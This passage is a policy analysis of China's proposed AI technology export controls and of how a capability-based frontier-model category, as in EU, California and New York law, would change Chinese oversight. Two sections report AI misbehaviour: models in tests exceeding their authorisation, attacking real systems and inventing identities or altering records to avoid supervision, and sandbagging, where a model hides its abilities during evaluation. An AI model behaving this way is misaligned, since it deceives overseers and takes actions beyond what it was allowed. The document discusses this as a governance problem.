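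In the firm's view, a company that licenses its weights to a foreign customer is exporting technology even if it keeps the intellectual property, because the customer gains the ability to use the technology. The same applies when a company moves a model to its own data centre in another country, even though no other company receives anything. If the company then serves local customers from that data centre, only the original transfer counts as an export.

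The exemption for lightweight versions on devices is less clear. A small model compressed for a mobile phone obviously fits, but a powerful workstation can run a much larger one. MOFCOM gave no detailed definition, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to assume that calling something an on-device model (端侧模型) puts it outside the controls.

National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same division in the biomedical part of the proposal. The draft would ban companies from selling ownership of a reusable platform for cell or gene therapy but allow services that use it. In both industries, the ministries are trying to keep the means of production in China while letting companies sell what they produce with them.

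### Open-source release

Open weights are difficult to control as exports because publishing them gives the technology to everyone at once, including people abroad. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a strict licensing rule would have threatened the way they compete. MOFCOM's answer is automatic licensing, which it describes as 即报即出, meaning roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports the export. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards and having chips made abroad.

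The draft excludes technology that is already public. Kimi K3 has more than enough parameters to meet the threshold, but its published weights would be outside the controls. Moonshot could still need a licence to give a foreign company its unpublished training code. ChinaTalk stresses this difference between open weights and full open source because most Chinese developers do not release their training data, data-processing systems or training code.

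The public-domain exclusion gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final catalogue takes effect, as ChinaTalk also points out. That would work against the rule's aim of slowing the spread of powerful technology. The strength of the incentive depends on how readily the ministries grant the automatic licence, and Akin notes that they have not released all the details. If approval is a formality, a company gains little by hurrying. Even then, officials would receive a report before each release, so they would know what was coming and could later tighten the procedure without creating a new one.

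### The registration already in force

Most of Announcement 48 is a proposal, but its registration requirement took effect on the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the 40 listed technologies. The requirement also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. A company halfway through a two-year licensing contract may therefore have had to register what it had not yet delivered.

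Registration is required in these situations:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it authorises someone abroad to use technology held in China, for example by licensing model weights;
- a foreign person or company becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- MOFCOM specifies another case.

ChinaTalk connects the rule on changes of control to Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, which the Chinese authorities had reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. Under the revised catalogue, officials could treat a similar purchase as a technology export without having to rely on their powers over investment.

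A company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. A developer can count parameters, but the top-ten condition is harder to check. On the registration form, the company states the recipient, the end use and the technology's level of secrecy. It also describes any exports that do not take place under a contract (不依据合同出口的具体情形), which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source publication and to code that a company shares with its own foreign branches. Before comments closed, Akin wrote that it was unsettled which activities companies must register.

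Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes registration as a way for officials to learn what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. Registration is not permission, and the firm warns that it also does not mean the technology is already on the prohibited or restricted list. Earlier revisions of the catalogue had no such interim system, according to ChinaTalk, which suggests that MOFCOM is collecting data before it decides what to license.

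The registration requirement gives the draft thresholds legal effect. A company must register to license a model with 2.1 trillion parameters to a customer in Malaysia, but not if the model has 1.9 trillion, ranks outside the top ten and meets none of the other entries. Neither the filing rules for generative AI services nor the security standard that supports them makes such a distinction. The registration requirement is probably the first binding duty in Chinese AI regulation that depends on a model's training compute or parameter count.

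### Dangerous abilities elsewhere on the list

The entry on large models does not mention weapons, hacking or loss of control. In other entries in the draft, however, the ministries propose to ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities and reaches certain benchmarks.

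These entries are closer to Anderljung and colleagues' list of abilities than the top-ten condition is. They are based on what a technology can do in a dangerous field, so a model's rank would not affect whether they apply. But they cover particular techniques and do not create a special class for general-purpose models that have those abilities. Under the draft, a company with a strong general coding model might have to check both the large-model entry and the one on finding vulnerabilities.

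The entries on agents also use measures of performance, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal says include how deeply an agent can carry out a task, how accurate and successful it is, and how well it can operate other systems. An agent that plans long tasks well could need a licence, while a high-performance agent used in defence or core government systems would again be banned from export. The drafters therefore consider both what an agent can do and where it is used, much as TC260 did when it graded risk by application, intelligence and scale.

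### Security or industrial advantage

MOFCOM gives safety as a reason for controlling AI technology. Its spokesperson said that AI risks had caused worldwide concern and that the controls should keep AI "under human control", a phrase that also appears in China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The ministry's main example, malicious code in the hands of non-state groups, explains the ban on malicious-code technology better than it explains the entry on large models.

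ChinaTalk puts the large-model entry among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, along with those on chip design and computing clusters. Details of the draft support this. The entry covers methods for faster training, which would help a competitor but be of little use to a criminal who already had a finished model. The ranking condition favors efficient and popular models. In explaining the controls, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted analysts on national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies, but no expert on catastrophic misuse.

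The treatment of open weights supports the same interpretation. The draft makes it easier to publish a model openly than to sell it to a single known customer, yet open publication should worry officials most if they mainly feared that criminals would get hold of a powerful model. The exemption for APIs is easier to reconcile with safety, since the developer keeps control of the model.

The large-model entry looks more like a control on valuable know-how than a precaution against what the models could do. Chinese officials may not see these as separate purposes, since Xi Jinping has said that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security. They may also accept some risk from open models in return for the influence those models give China abroad. MOFCOM promised additional help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织), which shows how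 closely the controls are connected with diplomacy.

### A frontier category called 大模型

In its questions and answers, MOFCOM writes 大模型 ("large models") and calls the controlled group 限制类大模型 ("large models in the restricted class"). It does not use the word 前沿 ("frontier"). ChinaTalk discusses the same entry under the heading "Frontier models", but that is the newsletter's own wording. A reader who searched the Chinese text for 前沿模型 would miss the closest thing to a frontier category that Chinese regulators had yet drafted.

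The entry singles out a small group of models near the top of the field. It uses training compute, which Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as a first way to identify frontier models, and it compares models with the best in the world, as the Bletchley Declaration does. In those respects it is a frontier category, even though its name is the ordinary word for a large model. The match is imperfect because a popular but modest model could qualify through call volume, and the wider restricted class also includes small models trained on important data.

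The export list entry identifies models by three thresholds, not by dangerous abilities as the English term "frontier model" does. A developer does not have to test for biological or cyber abilities to find out whether the entry applies, and a licence application would not by itself require such tests. The duty to obtain a licence begins only when the technology crosses the border. A company in Hangzhou could train a model that exceeds all three thresholds, use it in its own laboratory, and offer it to the Chinese public after the usual filing, all without an export licence.

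## What a capability-based frontier category would change in Chinese oversight

Chinese rules on domestic AI have no thresholds like those in the draft export list. A capability trigger would add one, with duties beginning when a model shows dangerous abilities in tests or when its planned training makes such abilities likely. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that work partly this way, though each combines compute and capability differently.

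### The laws of the EU, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act has a class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Evaluators establish these with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

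The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that the model will meet it. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, developers should know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish it, because large training runs take so much planning.

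In the EU, capability is the legal test and compute is the usual evidence for it. The Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists parameters, training data and compute first. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP because of its test results, or partly because millions of people use it. The number of users is closer to the scale criterion in TC260's Governance Framework 2.0 than to a measure of capability.

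The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says it can request access to a model for evaluation, require the developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations initially and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold.

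Test results don't affect whether a model falls into California's class. Capability matters at the next stage, when a large frontier developer decides which safeguards a model needs. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework with thresholds, which they choose themselves, for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

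The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, but does not need the state's permission for the release.

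New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition of a frontier model as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced a test of the developer's compute spending with California's revenue test.

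The earlier version would also have covered some smaller models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a clause under which a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on what that model had learned, would have counted as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million in compute. The definitions in the amending bill, on the New York State Senate website, have no such clause, so New York now relies on total compute alone.

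Under New York's law, as under California's, the developer sets its own capability thresholds. New York adds a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners and contacts but not the model's abilities, so it doesn't help officials identify the model's risks.

The difference between the European compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26 matters a great deal for Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use twice as much compute as the European threshold but only a fifth as much as the American one.

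### Six differences from present Chinese oversight

| Point | Chinese domestic rules in late 2026 | With a capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | Before a service opens to the public | During training, or when a developer plans it |
| What officials oversee | The service | Each model version whose abilities may have changed |
| Internal use | Exempt | Covered |
| What tests look for | Prohibited content in outputs | Ability to carry out dangerous tasks |
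| Open-weight release | No separate test | Test before publication, including of modified copies |
| Responsible agency | CAC, with other ministries | Undecided, but it would need specialist testers |

**When duties begin.** A capability-based trigger that applies during training must start from a forecast, usually based on planned compute, because the finished model can't be tested until it exists. Developers or officials must check the forecast with tests later. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training and intends to use enough compute to qualify. The Interim Measures don't cover this period. If a Chinese company trains a model for four months and spends another three preparing its chatbot, the CAC may first hear of the model seven months later than it would if the company had to give notice, based on planned compute, when training began.

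A capability-based category would tie testing to the model version instead of the service. If 300 companies build apps on one filed model, each app may need its own registration, but a capability test would examine the shared weights once. If a developer replaces the model behind a single app with a much stronger one, the public registry may show no change, as happened when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 shared one entry. A capability trigger would call for a new test. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, though it lets the developer decide what counts as substantial.

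Internal use is the clearest gap. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU AI Act sometimes exempts developers that build a model into their own system and use it for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory whose engineers rely on a model for daily work probably has a weaker claim to that exclusion than one still experimenting with it.

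A capability-based category would change what regulators test for. Suppose testers ask two chatbots how to break into the control system of a waterworks. The first refuses, and the second gives nonsensical instructions. The first would do better on a content test, but a capability test might show that it is much more dangerous, because its model could carry out the attack if someone removed the safeguards. A capability test would, however, miss a weak model that insults ethnic minorities, which the Chinese filing tests are meant to catch.

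Officials also learn little about open-weight models from filing tests. A developer may file a chatbot with good filters and then publish the model without them, and a developer that offers no app or API may have no service to file. SB 53 avoids this problem by defining "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. A Chinese rule could use the same definition and require the developer to try removing the safeguards before publishing the weights. The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines could then serve as thresholds for delaying a release.

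China would have to decide which agency oversees frontier models. Foreign governments have chosen very different bodies. The Commission uses its AI Office, California its emergency services office, and New York a new office inside its financial regulator, with running costs charged to large developers. In China, the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau could plausibly oversee tests of hacking ability, but tests of biological knowledge would require other experts. The industry ministry already has its own research institute, CAICT. A joint order like the one seven bodies issued in 2023 could divide the work, though companies might then have to pass several tests.

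### Three invented models under both systems

The effect on companies depends on whether China adds a capability trigger to its present rules or replaces them with it. The hypothetical rule considered here would require companies to give notice during training, test for dangerous abilities, protect the model's weights, report internal use and have the model independently tested before release. No Chinese draft contains this exact set of duties.

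The first model is a public chatbot with 500 million parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, training took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The second can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and only its laboratory's own engineers use it. Initial training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 2 × 10^24. The third is an open-weight model trained with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer's chatbot has passed filing, but an expert team can retrain the published weights to give serious help with a cyberattack.

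| Invented model | Duties now | Duties that appear with a capability trigger | Duties that vanish if the trigger replaces the present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small public chatbot | Filing and content tests, plus a security assessment if it can sway opinion | None | All of those listed under "now" |
| Cyber-capable laboratory model | None under the Interim Measures | Notice during training, ability tests, protection of weights, reports on internal use | None |
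| Open-weight model with a filed chatbot | Filing and content tests for the chatbot | Ability tests on modified copies and an independent test before the weights go out | The chatbot's filing and content tests, though the new duties remain |

If legislators add a capability trigger to the existing rules, all current duties remain, and a small chatbot's developer would have nothing new to report. Replacing the existing triggers would weaken protection against false information and privacy violations, which a chatbot can cause without being powerful. A regulator might still use capability grades to lighten some of the developer's duties, which would fit the graded supervision provided for in the Interim Measures.

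A capability-based category would most change the oversight of models that only a laboratory's own engineers can access. General laws on cybersecurity and data already apply to the developer, but under the new category officials could also ask how it protects the weights at this stage.

An open-weight model has to be tested independently before its developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't recall the copies afterward. Hosting sites and app makers that rely on a successful filing learn little from it about what a modified version of the model can do.

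The laboratory model's total compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for presuming that a model belongs in the class and far below the threshold in California and New York. The open-weight model is below both thresholds. If China copied the American threshold and used no other criterion, neither of the two dangerous models would be covered. Under a rule like the EU's, an evaluation or a designation could still bring the open-weight model into the class.

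### Chinese proposals for a capability trigger

The clearest recent proposal from inside a state institute is Hu Naying's *AI越界警示* ("A warning on AI overreach"), published in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph (新华每日电讯) in October 2026. Hu (呼娜英), deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, calls for graded management according to "model capability and potential harm" (依据模型能力与潜在危害实施分级管理). In 2023, CAICT had traced China's security assessments to concern about content. Hu writes that AI risk is now extending from harmful content to autonomous action.

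The article responds to reports that frontier models (前沿模型) had gone beyond their tasks during tests and entered real systems, and that some had invented identities or altered records to avoid supervision. CAICT ran its own tests and found that some frontier models, under particular conditions, exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu cautions that fetching public test answers does much less harm than breaking into a working system, that some of the tests switched off safeguards that the public versions have, and that deceptive behaviour doesn't establish that a model has human intentions.

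Hu wants risk management to cover research, testing, deployment and operation. Hu also wants developers to protect model weights and login credentials, and the rules to make clear who is responsible for high-risk training and testing. In Hu's view, highly autonomous models (高自主性模型) should undergo stronger independent testing before release and new assessments after a major update or when they gain tools or permissions. Reassessing a model when it gains tools or permissions is stricter than reassessing it only when the version changes, because the same weights can do more damage once an agent built on them can open files and send messages.

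These proposals would change at least three of the six points: when duties begin, what tests look for, and how officials treat new versions. But the article is an expert's argument in a state newspaper, not a regulatory plan, and it sets no threshold and names no agency to enforce one. Under its proposals, assessors would also consider the systems a model connects to and the permissions it has, so the grade would not depend on capability alone. Hu concedes that Chinese methods for testing models during research, measuring high-risk autonomy and monitoring models after deployment still need work.

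An academic proposal goes further but is less practical. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from the possibility of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He defines a safety threshold (安全阈值) as the point in a system's development after which people can no longer control its risks. He argues that a fixed threshold will either hold back technology unnecessarily or stop protecting people when conditions change. He proposes adjusting the threshold using information about the system's internal state, its environment and past accidents. Developers would have to justify each change to outside reviewers.

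Weng also proposes a list that matches capabilities to risks (“能力—风险”对应清单), based on a system's cognitive complexity and power to act. A model that can write code on its own would go into the high-risk class and undergo a monthly "cognitive audit". A robot's developer would pay a deposit proportional to the maximum damage the robot could do.

The list is a capability trigger, since a model could enter the high-risk class without a public service or any users. But general-purpose models can now ordinarily write code, so a literal reading of the test would cover thousands of modest programming assistants along with the few models that can break into protected networks. A workable rule would need a harder test, such as whether a model can take over a defended computer without help. Weng's moving threshold is also a problem for companies, which need to know before an expensive training run what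 the rule will require when the run ends.

### Objections to a capability trigger

The most serious objection is that officials may be unable to measure the capabilities the rule depends on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. Brian Tse of Concordia AI is a co-author, so this view is not held only outside China. A model may also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

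A developer can get a low score by using a weak test, even if the model does nothing deceptive. Suppose the threshold for stricter duties is 20 solved tasks out of 40 on a hacking test. The developer gives its model an hour and no tools, and it solves eight. An outside team gives the same model a day and a debugger, and it solves 26. The same model falls below the threshold in one test and above it in the other, and the developer has a commercial reason to prefer the weaker test.

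Companies' record of setting their own thresholds is also discouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The highest score was 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover only written commitments, and companies' practice may be better or worse. Still, the low scores make California's decision to let developers choose their own thresholds look weak.

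The usual reply is to use independent testers, set the threshold below the dangerous level, and try hard to draw out a model's abilities. Stelling and colleagues also describe "if-then" rules, which state in advance what level of protection a given test result requires and have the developer pause if it can't provide that protection. The Commission's ability to request model access helps with under-testing. None of these measures fully solves the problem of hidden abilities, which is a reason to use the trigger to add precautions but not to treat a low score as proof of safety.

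Compute is much easier to measure than capability, but compute thresholds miss efficient models, as the three-model comparison shows. They can also include mediocre models that were trained badly using a great deal of compute.

Legislators have partly anticipated this. The recital behind the European compute threshold, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, describes the threshold as initial and states that the Commission should adjust it and add measures of capability. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on both criteria, which is a good reason to keep it as an initial screen. A Chinese rule would also need a way to include models based on test results, because Chinese developers often have to economise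 on compute.

A narrow frontier category would leave out many common harms. A cheap voice generator can help a fraudster, and a poor medical assistant can delay treatment, but neither would qualify under a test for advanced hacking ability. This is a strong objection to replacing the present rules with such a category, but a weak one to adding it, because China already regulates generated content and labelling through other instruments. SB 53's findings similarly acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

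The burden would fall on the leading firms that Beijing most wants to succeed. Extra tests could delay a release while a foreign competitor goes ahead, and a developer near the threshold might hold back a model or test it less thoroughly to avoid crossing it. Supporters can answer that few companies would be affected and that those are best able to pay. California's findings give the same reason for sparing smaller firms behind the frontier.

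California's revenue test would be risky to copy, however. A company with sales of $400 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer under California's rules. It must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework with capability thresholds. If a start-up with modest sales built China's most dangerous model, a revenue threshold could exempt it from the most relevant duties. Scaling the cost of testing to the company's size, or having the state pay for the independent test, would reduce the burden without creating that exemption.

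The last objection is that China doesn't need a new category because its grading system could serve the same purpose. Governance Framework 2.0 already includes a system's level of intelligence among its criteria, and the Interim Measures provide for classification and grading. The objection is largely right that the law and vocabulary are already in place, but it is less convincing about the criteria, which combine ability with use and scale. Grading would serve the same purpose only if a dangerous test result were enough by itself to put a model in a high grade, including before launch.

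### A new word or a new trigger

All six differences come from changing what triggers oversight, and none requires the word 前沿 ("frontier"). If the CAC replaced 大模型 ("large model") with 前沿模型 ("frontier model") throughout its guidance, a developer would still file the same services and run the same tests. By contrast, MOFCOM's draft in Announcement 48 proposed numerical thresholds but kept the term 大模型.

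Some of the six changes would be much easier than others. TC260 could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the national standard without any change to the Interim Measures. The CAC could announce that a large increase in a model's capabilities counts as a major change to a service and requires a new security assessment. It has already introduced registration as a separate procedure through practice alone. Both steps would cover only services offered to the public, and the standard would remain a recommendation.

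Regulators would need a new binding rule to impose duties during training and internal use, because the Interim Measures exempt both when a company offers no service to the public. They would also need one to set a test for developers that publish weights without running a service. Drafters could cite Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law in support, but a general AI law would give such a rule a firmer basis. The rule would also have to name the responsible agency, because a capability threshold doesn't give any ministry the power to inspect a laboratory.

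A shared term would make it easier for Chinese and foreign officials comparing incident reports to tell that they meant similar systems, and the English term's suggestion of danger would be less likely to get lost in translation. Officials would still have to compare definitions. California and New York call their class "frontier models", while the EU's law uses the term "systemic risk", but only the EU's class can include a model because of its capabilities.
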